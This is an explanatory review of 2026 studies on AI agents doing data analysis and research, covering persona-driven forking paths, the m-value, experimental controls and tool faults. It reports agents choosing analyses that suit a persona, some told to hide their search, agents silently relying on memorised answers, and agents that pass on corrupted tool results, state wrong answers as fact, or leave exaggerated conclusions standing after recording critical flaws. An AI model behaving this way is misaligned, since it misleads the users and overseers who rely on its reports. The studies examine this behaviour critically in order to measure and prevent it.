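Defensible choices about how to analyse data make a large difference to the results human analysts get. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five people independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 published studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance. Studies of this kind report the analysts' final results, but usually not the steps that led to them.

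Agents leave a log, so researchers can follow the whole process. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents four questions on which scientists disagree, each with a real dataset. The questions were about four effects: immigration on support for the welfare state, coffee on health, social media on teenagers' mental health, and the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question, they wrote two opposed personas, such as a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and one who wants much looser ones. They ran 20 agents per persona, or 160 in total, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Claude Code harness. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously and told none to reach a particular result.

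Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round, it fitted ten statistical models, read the results and explained what it would change next. After the tenth round, it picked one of its 100 models as its main finding.

In the first round, agents with opposed personas got almost identical results on all four questions. The gap widened over the following rounds as they explored different kinds of analysis. It widened again when each agent chose its final model, because the results of that model fit the persona's view better than those of the agent's average model from round ten.

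For immigration, the researchers measured how much welfare support changed with each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. The average estimates of the two groups of agents differed by 0.020, or two percentage points of support. Among 42 human teams who had analysed the same survey, the difference was 0.028. The comparison is rough because Miao and colleagues classed human teams as pro- or anti-immigration by how strongly they believed that immigration reduces welfare support, which is not quite a political view. In z-scores, the difference was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the humans.

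The researchers also shuffled the immigration figures among the countries and survey years, which removed any systematic link with welfare attitudes. Agents with opposing personas still reported opposite conclusions on this negative control. The gap was 0.008, less than half the gap on the real data, but it can only have come from how the agents analysed the data and chose what to report.

In one example from the logs, two agents ran nearly the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded them as a consistent sign that immigration lowers support. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to adjust for differences between countries. That criticism is sound, but it applied equally to the anti-immigration agent's regression, and that agent did not look for a flaw in a result that suited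 its position. An observer who saw only the pro-immigration agent's log might credit it with detecting a flaw in its own method. An agent that criticises its methods only when the results go against its position will bias its conclusions.

Along with a belief, the personas included instructions for agents to approach empirical analysis from that perspective and to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible. Every round began with a reminder to "recall your perspective on this research question". Miao and colleagues describe their experiment as a test of belief alone, but these instructions come fairly close to asking for a biased reading. The agents also had to try 100 models, whether or not they saw any need to. The gap is therefore best taken as evidence of what agents can do under pressure from a prompt. An agent with no persona might still favor its own hypothesis,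 but this experiment did not measure that.

Two variations make the result more credible. The gap also appeared with a different model and harness, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex. It also appeared when the researchers fixed in advance the one measure of immigration and the one measure of welfare support that agents had to report on, so agents reached different conclusions even when they could not choose those measures themselves.

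### What the reviewers passed

Miao and colleagues then tested whether reviewers would find fault with the reported analyses. The AI reviewer was GPT-5.4, a different model from the one that had done the analyses. It received the research question, a description of the dataset and a structured summary of the chosen analysis, and had to judge whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Pass rates did not differ significantly between opposed personas.

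People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field reviewed 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI agent had produced them. Each analysis had three reviewers, and 31 of the 40 (78%) were passed by a majority of their reviewers.

Before the review, another agent had checked each analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary, so the 86% applies to corrected work. The human reviewers also agreed with one another only weakly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that "no major error" is a loose standard in this kind of research.

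More importantly, the reviewers had no way to detect selection. They saw only one of the 100 models and were instructed not to count a different defensible choice as a mistake. The high pass rates show that the opposite conclusions came mostly from analyses that look acceptable individually, but a reviewer with access to the log might not have passed the same reports.

### The m-value

Even when a reported analysis has no visible fault, its result may be unusual among those that other reasonable analyses would have given. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), the probability that another defensible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

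Call the dataset D and let A be an analysis path, meaning the full set of choices that turns the data into one result. T(D, A) is that result, for instance a z-score, and t₀ is the result that someone reported. Π is a probability distribution over the defensible paths, which states how likely an analyst is to take each one. Then

m(t₀; Π) = 2 × min{ P(T(D, A) ≤ t₀), P(T(D, A) ≥ t₀) }, with A drawn from Π

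The formula doubles the share of analyses in the tail where the reported result falls, as a two-sided p-value does, because a result can be extreme in either direction.

Suppose an agent reports a z-score of 2.6, and 2 of the 100 logged analyses it is compared with gave 2.6 or more. The smaller tail is 2/100, so m = 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. The standard error of this estimate is 2 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 100), or about 0.028, so 100 analyses are too few to distinguish an m-value of 0.04 from one of 0.08.

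A p-value is based on how the result would vary if the same analysis were run on new data, whereas the m-value is based on how it would vary if the same data were analyzed differently. If a reported result were drawn at random from Π, its m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it would be below 0.05 only 5% of the time. If many more than 5% of a set of published results have m-values below 0.05, the set is not a random sample of the analyses in Π.

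### Agentic Bootstrap

Nobody could calculate m-values easily before, because human researchers rarely record the analyses they discard. Miao and colleagues estimate Π by having agents generate analyses in large numbers, a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, it went as follows:

1. A language model received the dataset and question and wrote three personas: pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral.
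2. The researchers ran 20 agents with each persona, and each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds as before.
3. The harness logged every model, which gave about 6,000, including all those that an agent would never have reported.
4. The researchers removed models with unusable estimates and put the rest through the same repair and AI review as the final reports. This left 4,392.
5. They used the results of these models as the estimate of Π.
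6. They found where each reported result fell in this distribution and calculated its m-value. To work out the uncertainty, they resampled whole runs, because models from the same run resemble one another.

The agents' work cost about $100, and the resulting distribution can serve for any claim about the same question and data.

Among the 4,392 models, 71% gave a negative estimate, and the middle 95% of z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9. Someone could therefore have reported either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one from the same data. The matching range of effect sizes was about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the limited sample did.

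The measure of immigration mattered most. Models that used the share of residents born abroad had about one-ninth the odds of a positive result, after adjustment for other choices, while models that used the yearly flow of migrants had about five times the odds. The odds of using flows were roughly twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. So the agents had skewed the results available to them before they made their final choice.

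Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If these had been random draws from Π, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

Some human results may fall in the tails for reasons other than selection. The agents' models had been through a repair step that corrected their statistical inference, and the paper describes no such step for the human analyses. A common mistake in this kind of data is to treat people from the same country as independent, which makes standard errors too small and z-scores too large. If some human teams did this, their results would fall in the tails even without selection. About a fifth of the human analyses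 also used types of model that the agents never tried, and such an analysis can look extreme simply because its type is missing from Π.

### Which distribution of analyses?

Every m-value depends on Π. Suppose 2 of 100 analyses by neutral agents are as extreme as a reported result, as are 10 of 100 by agents that favor the claim. With the neutral agents alone, m is 0.04 and the claim looks unusual. Pooling the two groups gives 12 of 200, so m rises to 0.12 and the claim looks unremarkable. Someone who wanted to defend a claim could choose personas that favor it, so the m-value is open to the same manipulation it is meant to expose.

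Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value depends on the harness, personas and prompts, and say that anyone who reports one should fix and disclose all three. They also rebuilt the distribution with GPT-5.4 in Codex. The two versions agreed on whether a human analysis had an m-value below 0.05 in 93% of cases. That is reassuring about the choice of model, although both versions used the same general procedure.

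The procedure may also make the test too lenient. Two-thirds of the runs came from agents with opposed personas, whose later rounds had drifted towards the conclusions they favored. Their analyses widen the distribution, so an extreme claim looks less extreme than it would among analyses by agents with no view. Π also weights each kind of analysis by how often agents tried it, which reflects their habits and is a poor measure of quality. If 95 agents ignore an important confounder and five adjust for it, the five will look like outliers.

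A claim with a large m-value can also be false. Nearly every defensible analysis of readings from the faulty thermometer will find a fever, so the claim of a fever will have a large m-value even though it is a method artefact. The m-value can detect an unusual choice of analysis, but not a fault that all the analyses share.

### Agents told to look for support

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, varied how openly they asked for a favorable result in the prompt. Their agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets. The first was used to study whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, a question on which 29 human teams had split 20 to 9. The second came from a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and the third from surveys about television news and political views. The researchers specified in advance what quantity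 each agent had to estimate, but let the agent choose how to estimate it.

The study used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models) and five personas. One persona was neutral, one thought the hypothesis was probably false and one was convinced that it was true. The other two had instructions to search through many analyses for the strongest support, and the more extreme of these also had instructions not to mention the search.

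An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full log of each of the 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 (67%). The sceptical persona and the most extreme support-seeking persona differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, in the share of runs that concluded in favor of the hypothesis. These figures are an upper range for the effect of prompting, because they compare an agent that doubts the hypothesis with one told to support it. The sceptical and convinced personas, neither of which had instructions to search, differed modestly.

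That seems to conflict with the finding that opposed beliefs led Miao's agents to opposite conclusions. The most likely reason is the amount of searching each study required or allowed. Miao and colleagues made every agent fit 100 models and kept reminding it of its perspective, but agents with opposed beliefs still barely differed after the first ten models. Bertran and colleagues let their agents explore as much or as little as they liked. If this explanation is right, a prior belief does little harm in a short analysis and much more in a long one. But the two studies also used different models, questions and measures of disagreement, and no one has varied only the length of the search.

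Unlike Miao's reviewers, the auditor had the whole log and could see the search. It rejected 53% and 57% of the runs by the two support-seeking personas, compared with 21 to 23% for the other three. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not eliminate them. Some agents instructed to find support evidently did so in ways that the auditor considered legitimate.

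Bertran and colleagues also gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them deviate where they thought it justified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. Forking paths are a smaller danger when the method is closely specified. Rerunning a published method this way shows how much its description left open.

### Mapping the choices

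Judging whether an agent selected its analysis requires knowing the alternatives. Both studies described these using categories that the researchers had drawn up. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) instead derived them from the code that agents had written. It used 204 of Bertran's runs on the football data, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with analyses by 19 human teams.

Their system uses language models to find each decision in a script, along with any sentence in the report that describes it. It then groups identical decisions into "options" and rival options into "forks". To decide whether two options are rivals, it mainly checks whether one competent analyst could do both in the same script, in which case it treats them as separate decisions.

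The 223 analyses contained 317 forks with 777 options. Most forks came up in only a few analyses. Balaji and colleagues called a fork pivotal if at least a quarter of the analyses reached it and those analyses divided substantially over which option to choose. They measured division by the effective number of options, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of analyses choosing each option. An even split between two options gives 2, and a 90% to 10% split gives about 1.2. Seventeen forks passed the threshold of 1.5.

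The method of estimating standard errors was the fork most closely associated with whether an analysis supported the hypothesis. Few readers would expect this choice to decide the conclusion. The association is observational, since agents chose their own combinations of options. A model based on dozens of forks predicted only about 29% of the variation in verdicts on analyses that were not used to fit it.

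Balaji and colleagues also compared the code with the written reports. From the prose alone, their system recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' analyses and 53% of those in the human ones. By a stricter measure, 7 to 9% of decisions appeared in the code but nowhere in the report, although this rate roughly doubled when they used a different model. A list of categories drawn up by researchers also misses decisions. The one that Bertran and colleagues used had no counterpart for 60% of the decision points that analyses reached most often.

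The map depends on decisions by language models, and repeated runs on identical input produced between 281 and 317 forks. The common forks were stable, however. All 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached were the same in two independent builds. Balaji and colleagues designed their viewer not to show which direction each option pushes a result, because people could easily use that information to choose an analysis by its result.

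### What an agent can find by checking its own analysis

An agent that checks its chosen analysis for errors may correctly find none. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, each agent picked one of 100 models after seeing their results, which made its conclusion unreliable. It then wrote a script that reproduced the chosen model, with instructions to leave out the code for all the others. The script can be free of errors, but it contains no record of how the agent selected the model.

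The agent has more information than a reader of the script, at least while the earlier rounds are still in its context. It could report how many models it had fitted and where its chosen result fell among them, in effect calculating an m-value from its own log. However, by the last round, a pro-immigration agent's log is full of models that favor its view, so an extreme result will look more typical there than among analyses by agents with other views. This is a reason to take the comparison set from several agents with different starting points, as Agentic Bootstrap does.

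A log may also contain just one test, as when a researcher looks at the averages for men and women before choosing which group to test. To recognise the problem, an agent would have to consider what it would have done if the averages had looked different.

An agent could check whether its search can produce the original result without any real effect by shuffling the data and repeating the entire search, including every round and the final selection. If the full search regularly finds an effect of similar size in shuffled data, it can. Rerunning only the chosen model on shuffled data would not reveal the effect of selection, because a sound model would still give false positives at the expected rate of about 5%. The agent that repeats the search should not know that the data are shuffled, since it might otherwise search less hard.

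Miao and colleagues ran a version of this check on their agents, rather than having the agents run it. Neither they nor Bertran and colleagues tested whether an agent would run the check unprompted, or would withdraw its finding if the check failed. Developers can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by withholding some data until it has committed to an analysis, or by using e-values, a measure of evidence that can remain valid however often the agent looks at the results. A system that automatically keeps whichever candidate scores best on the test data can make the problem worse.

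## Telling a method artefact from a property of the system

Reanalysing the faulty thermometer's readings does not expose the fault, because each reading combines two quantities:

y = s + b

where s is the patient's true temperature and b is the error the thermometer adds. A reading of 39 °C fits s = 39 and b = 0, and it fits s = 37 and b = 2 equally well. To separate the two, the investigator has to hold one fixed while the other changes. Measuring a healthy person, whose temperature is about 37, reveals b. Measuring the same patient with a second thermometer keeps s the same and changes b.

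Philosophers call the general version of this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem. Every prediction depends on assumptions about instruments, samples and code as well as on the hypothesis being tested, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong but not which one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes from this that the most informative next step may be a quality-control experiment rather than another test of the theory.

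*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which sets out a method for testing language models, recommends always checking the instrument before the system. It argues that an instrument defect can look like any system defect, but that a system defect can't look like an instrument defect. The second claim is too strong. In the isopropyl ester case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 blamed its simulation for a mismatch that its own wrong hypothesis had caused. Checking the instrument first is still good advice, provided that the investigator tests the instrument rather than just suspecting it.

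### What each control can rule out

*Scientific Agents* (2026), which evaluates standing instructions for agents in scientific professions, includes an instruction to report a positive control alongside the negative one. The positive control shows that the procedure can detect an effect that is present. An investigator can also change the instrument or one step of the analysis to check for an artefact.

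| Check | What the investigator does | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control | applies the same method where the effect is absent | the method produces the effect by itself | whether the method misses real effects |
| Positive control | applies the same method where the effect is present | the method misses or shrinks real effects | whether the method also finds effects that do not exist |
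| Second instrument | measures the same thing with different apparatus | at least one instrument is wrong, if they disagree | which one is wrong, and any fault they share |
| Changed pipeline | keeps the raw data and alters one processing step | the result depends on that step | which version of the step is right, and faults in all other steps |

A control can rule out only the faults it would have exposed. Two thermometers calibrated against the same faulty standard will agree, so their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash that made this kind of mistake. The agent had to judge evidence whose locations did not make sense, but the verification tool it called checked only the times. When the evidence passed this check, the agent reported that everything was in full alignment.

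### An invented example: the parser that reversed a ranking

Suppose an agent compares two language models, A and B, on 200 questions. A parser, a short program that extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the answer key, marks 142 of A's answers correct and 126 of B's. The agent reports 71% for A and 63% for B and concludes that A is better. But the parser rejects 20 of B's correct answers because they appear in the middle of a sentence. Counting those, B has 146 correct answers, or 73%, which puts it ahead of A.

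Rereading the report will not expose this error, because it happened when the parser turned answers into scores, and the report contains only the scores. The percentages and the conclusion follow from the counts, and the agent may have added a plausible explanation, such as that B struggles with questions that need several steps. Running B again would not help, because the parser would reject the same kind of answer. Adding 2,000 questions would only shrink the margin of error around the wrong number.

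A negative control would miss the fault too. If the agent feeds the parser blank or wrong answers, the parser correctly rejects them all.

Only the positive control works. The agent takes answers that it knows to be correct, writes them in B's format and checks that the parser accepts every one. They must be in B's format because the parser would accept all correct answers in A's. If someone instead ran a random 30 of B's 146 correct answers through the parser, the chance that all 30 would pass is below 1%.

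A second instrument would also work. A person who regraded ten of the 74 answers that the parser marked wrong for B would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that was right. They would also need to regrade some of A's rejected answers, because correcting only one model's score would introduce a new bias.

Finally, the agent could change the pipeline by using a more tolerant parser. A would stay at 71% and B would rise to 73%. When a measurement changes with the apparatus but the property being measured stays the same, *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) classes this as a validity failure, not a difference in capability. But the change in B's score alone doesn't show which parser is right. The tolerant parser might mark wrong answers as correct because they mention the right option in passing, so it needs a negative control of its own.

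The control removes B's apparent deficit, but the corrected scores do not show that B is better. The gap is four questions out of 200, or 2 percentage points, and its standard error is about 4.5 points if the two sets of scores are treated as independent.

### Broken measurements in real investigations

A scoring fault can also make results look better than they are. *AIRA_2* (2026) gives an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. Predictions were scored by log-loss, a penalty for poor predictions, where zero is perfect. The agent's code stored the true outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function then returned 0.0 whatever the model predicted, so the search procedure ranked an unremarkable solution as its best. Scoring random guesses would have exposed the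 bug, because they would also have received 0.0. *Beyond Leaderboards* requires a similar check, in which an agent that does nothing must lose.

*Agon* (2026) reports a robotics experiment in which the trained policy never touched its target in 1,280 episodes, yet every episode was recorded as completing normally. The agent accepted videos of grippers closing on empty air as ordinary evidence. A motionless robot's episodes would presumably have been recorded the same way, so this is another case where a negative control would be useful.

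People building tests for agents make similar mistakes. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a simulated database that silently returned wrong results in four ways. For example, it ignored misspelled field names, so an agent that meant to filter the records got all of them. Another fault completely suppressed one of the behaviours the researchers wanted to measure. No test failed, but the researchers found this fault by looking for ways their instrument might be protecting the agent, and they threw out 51 runs.

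### Controls on the agent itself

When an agent does the analysis, it is part of the method, and researchers can test it with controls as they would any other instrument. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex this way on 11 datasets, each paired with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes).

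For the negative control, the researchers shuffled every column independently. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times unshuffled and 100 times shuffled. Across runs, they varied details that should make no difference, such as the column names or a sentence in the prompt stating the expected answer. For a positive control, they built artificial outcomes in which a real signal explained 0, 1 or 10% of the variance. The agent's answers rose with the signal except on two datasets, where the signal ran opposite to the direction of the effect in the question.

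They compared the real and shuffled runs with an overlap coefficient:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are the distributions of the agent's answers. An overlap of 0 means the agent always answers differently on real data and noise, and an overlap of 1 means it answers identically. A yes counted as trustworthy only if the average was clearly above 50 and the overlap was below 0.2.

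Five datasets met both conditions and five met neither. The remaining dataset, on class sizes in California schools, would have passed without the shuffled control. Its average answer was 55.8, slightly more positive than the 53.5 for a dataset on mortgage lending, which passed. But the school answers overlapped with the shuffled ones by 0.280, above the threshold of 0.2, compared with 0.102 for mortgages. The threshold is a matter of choice, and the school data would have passed at 0.3.

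On some shuffled datasets, the agent still reported a strong relationship. It had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. Rewolinski and colleagues also asked a supervising agent to read each analysis and estimate how often a rerun would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated only weakly with the actual rerun results, at 0.34 for real data and 0.18 for shuffled data, so reading one analysis was a poor substitute for running the control.

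Shuffling columns can expose an artefact of the analysis, but not one that entered when someone collected the data. Suppose nurses measured the patients on a drug with the faulty thermometer and everyone else with a good one. The dataset would contain a real association between the drug and high readings. Shuffling would remove that association, so the agent would correctly find nothing in the shuffled data, and the check would not reveal that the fever was false.

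### An agent that studies another model

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) encountered the attribution problem while testing an agent that does interpretability research, the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. The agent explains circuits, groups of components inside a language model that together perform one task. Most of these components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones. The others are MLPs, which transform the information at each position.

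The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and examined one component at a time. It received 20 example prompts, some initial measurements and four tools:

- The logit lens translates a component's output into the words it makes more likely.
- Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures how the model's prediction changes.
- The attention tool lists how much weight a head gives to each earlier word.
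- The token tool numbers the pieces of text in a prompt, so that the agent can choose where to measure.

In each round, the agent analysed the latest results, wrote several hypotheses and requested experiments to decide between them, often on prompts it had invented. It stopped when it submitted a final hypothesis. On average, it took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions.

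The researchers chose six tasks whose circuits human experts had already explained.

| Task | Model under study | What the model must predict | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | "Mary", after a sentence in which John gives a drink to someone | 18 heads |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | the same | 14 heads |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | an end year later than the start year | 8 heads, 4 MLPs |
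| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | the last letter of a three-letter acronym | 8 heads |
| Colored objects | GPT-2 medium | the color of one object in a list | 27 heads |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | the object in a given box | 64 heads |

Another model, GPT-5, judged which published description each of the agent's explanations matched. The agent did fairly well but rarely matched the experts perfectly. A baseline did about equally well. In it, Claude explained the component in a single pass from a fixed set of tool outputs, with no chance to design an experiment.

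Haklay and colleagues note that the score ignores the research process, including the agent's tests on new prompts. Those tests may also have added little, and comparing final explanations does not show whether they helped. The published explanations are also an imperfect standard. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia a "previous-token" head, but over 150 new examples it gave the previous token the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent could therefore score lower for correctly rejecting that label.

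A more serious problem was that Claude already knew much of the indirect-object circuit. When the researchers asked about it without providing any experimental results, Claude named the published paper and listed many of the exact heads with their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During its investigations, Claude had never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology. This silence was not necessarily deceptive, because Claude had been instructed to base its conclusions on experimental results and had not been asked whether it already knew the answer. But a reader of its reports would have assumed that every conclusion came from the experiments.

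### Mixing noise into the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its measurements or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the measurements on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Every tool returned

(1 − α) × original result + α × permuted result

where the permuted result contains the same numbers in random order. At α = 0 the agent saw the true measurements, and at α = 1 it saw only shuffled ones. The researchers tried seven levels, each with three random seeds. Both the agent and the one-shot baseline got clearly worse only when α rose above 0.7. Between 0 and 0.7, their accuracy barely changed.

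Success at moderate noise may have come from memory of the circuit, or from the true pattern still being visible. Rough arithmetic makes the second explanation plausible. In one of the agent's measurements, a head gave 0.87 of its attention to the correct name. Suppose the prompt has 15 tokens and the tool shuffles each prompt differently. At α = 0.7, the correct name still averages about 0.31 across prompts, while other words average 0.05. At α = 0.9, the averages are about 0.15 and 0.06, and with only ten prompts, chance could easily hide the difference. A system with no memory of the circuit might therefore also start to fail above α = 0.7.

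The scores collapsed at high noise, so memory alone did not produce them, but it may still have helped at low noise, where the scores stayed stable. Repeating the test on a circuit that Claude could not have read about would show whether it did, because Claude would then have only the visible pattern to work from.

The experiment was also a chance to study fault detection. At α = 1, a head's attention would jump to a random word in every prompt, which ought to make an investigator suspect the tool. In both the main text and the appendix on noise, however, Haklay and colleagues report only how accurate the explanations were, not whether the agent ever remarked that its data looked wrong.

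### Changing the evidence behind a known answer

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether newer agents rely on memory or evidence. They begin with a short proof that a single run cannot answer this question. For any record of a run, there are two possible agents that would both have produced exactly that record but would respond differently if the data changed, so a grader with only that record cannot tell them apart.

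They therefore took 18 biology questions about gene activity in individual cells and made three edited versions of each dataset. The first changed only the order and labels of the data, which should not affect the answer. The second removed the evidence for the answer, and the third reversed that evidence so that another option became correct. Agents running on three Claude models got 95% of the questions right with the original data and 83% with no data.

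In 35% of runs where the evidence was missing, the Claude agents said that the data were insufficient to answer the question. In 84% of those runs, they still gave the original answer. One agent, which had to name the gene that identifies cells lining blood vessels, noticed that PECAM1 was absent from the dataset but answered PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". The format encouraged this because the agents had to choose one of the options. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the credit that agents received for the original answer fell by more than half.

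When the evidence contradicted the original answer, the agents followed the evidence in 61% of runs and kept the answer in 30%. Keeping it can be reasonable, because a fault in the data is a sensible explanation when a dataset contradicts well-established biology, and here someone had tampered with the data. But a scientist who reasoned this way would report the conflict, and in most of the runs where the agents kept the answer, they never mentioned one. They did register some doubt in a separate field for stating whether the data supported their answer. They claimed full support in only 13% of the runs where they kept the answer, compared with 84% of those where they followed the new evidence.

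Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, which left the evidence intact but made prior knowledge hard to use. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents had already been able to analyse the data correctly, but had often favoured what they already knew over their analysis.

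### Faults planted in tools and data

A direct test of attribution would give an agent a broken tool and record what it blames for the faulty results. Several studies from 2026 come close to this, mostly with short tasks.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. At these rates, if one trial in ten contained a quiet fault and the rest had no fault, only about one in five of the agents' alarms would be correct.

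The form of the fault also mattered in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), which planted nine types of fault in tools that worked with real files, databases and a local web server. Across 2,100 runs, the four agents recovered and answered correctly 19 to 68% of the time, and stated a wrong answer as fact 6 to 26% of the time. The rate of wrong answers stated as fact rose to as much as 38% when the tool returned only part of the data, while outright refusals mostly led agents to admit failure. Preventing the agents from writing out their reasoning increased these wrong answers by 8.3 percentage points, so some of the checking evidently happens in the written reasoning.

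Agents may notice a bad tool result without reporting it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with corrupted results from a web search, a code executor and a second language model. On average, agents adopted the corrupted result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. In their reasoning, they sometimes questioned the result or stated the right answer, but they still passed the corrupted content to the user and rarely mentioned the conflict. Prompting them to verify tool results reduced the problem for all three tools.

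*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that agents given persistently misleading feedback from a tool could end up performing worse than matched agents given no feedback. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI systems detected a problem in about 7% of the runs that retrieved a corrupted dataset.

Few experiments put these faults inside a full scientific investigation and count how often the agent correctly identifies its apparatus as the cause. Adopting a wrong value, flagging a problem and tracing the problem to its source are different outcomes, and the rates above mostly measure the first two. The design of *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) is suitable for measuring the third. It plants unit-conversion bugs, out-of-date summaries and swapped treatment and control labels in data tools but leaves the source tables untouched, so an agent could locate a fault by recalculating from the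 raw data. *SleuthBench* (2026) also plants faults in tables, but some of its questions ask what is wrong with the data, and an agent that can answer them might not look for a fault unprompted.

### When agents do suspect the apparatus

Agents sometimes diagnose faults that nobody planted. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent that, in several runs, reported errors in the operator's files. Two agents found that a checking program crashed because someone had left placeholders unfilled. Another traced invalid numerical results to a flaw in the operator's method and documented a fix. Those faults caused a crash or an invalid number, but one agent also noticed that two supposedly different benchmark files were identical, which no error message would have revealed.

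Stronger models can also design good controls. In an example from *EurekaBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra studied a simulated worm's nervous system. Its intervention changed both a cell's electrical conductance and its starting voltage, so either could have caused the smaller response that followed. The agent adjusted another input until the starting voltages matched to within 0.0001 millivolts. The response was still about 36 times smaller, which ruled out the voltage as the sole cause. The example comes from a list of good practices, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

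Agents operating a real scanning tunnelling microscope, which images surfaces atom by atom, sometimes recognised that something was wrong but could not identify the cause. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (2026) suggests that this may happen because the evidence is indirect, the agent never considers the right explanation, or the instrument's software does not expose the necessary measurement. More careful reasoning could help with the first two problems but not the third, because an agent cannot run a control that its tools do not allow.

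An agent also needs to be allowed to report that a measurement failed. *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent could accept a fitted value, adjust the fit within set limits or return no value. The standard procedure had failed on 20 of 203 spectra. The agent repaired 16 of these and returned no value for the other four, which would have produced unreliable numbers if it had been forced to give one. However, all 20 failures were already apparent, and the agent kept all 183 values that the standard procedure had returned, so the experiment provides no example of the agent rejecting a plausible number from a faulty fit.

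## What agents do with the flaws they find in their own work

Finding a flaw in a method does little good if the agent reports the result anyway. Fei and colleagues' dataset, AutoResearchEval, contains 800 complete investigations in which the agent reviewed its own work and could still change its conclusion. In 660 of them (82.5%), the agent recorded a critical problem during its review and left the conclusion as it was.

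### The 800 investigations

Fei and colleagues started from 5,878 scientific papers and discarded those that needed private data, relied entirely on laboratory work or answered their question in a single step. They used the rest to write 100 tasks in seven fields, including biology, chemistry and geophysics. In 70 of the tasks, they told the agent what the field believed and what remained unexplained, but gave it no measure of its progress towards an answer. The other 30 had a numerical target, such as the best published score on a dataset.

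Eight models attempted each task once. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.7-Max ran in the Claude Code harness, GPT-5-mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Gemini CLI. Each run could last up to four hours.

The instructions required the agent to state in advance what result would prove its hypothesis wrong, and later to consider at least one other explanation for what it found. In the last of the six stages, the agent had to reopen its report, read it as a sceptical peer reviewer and add a review naming the weakest point in the argument.

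A separate agent, running on Claude Opus 5, then examined the log, code, data and report of each run and listed what had gone wrong. A second pass matched these problems to 45 failure patterns, which Fei and colleagues group under four root causes.

| Root cause | Patterns | Share of all labels | Most common pattern | Runs with that pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims cut off from the evidence | 12 | 31.0% | the method does not support the conclusion | 77.5% |
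| Shallow reasoning and failure to adapt | 13 | 27.6% | the agent records a severe flaw and does not fix it | 82.5% |
| Shortcuts and one-sided reporting | 13 | 33.5% | the report exaggerates findings and hides failures | 78.1% |
| Engineering faults | 7 | 7.9% | code errors and unstable calculations | 25.8% |

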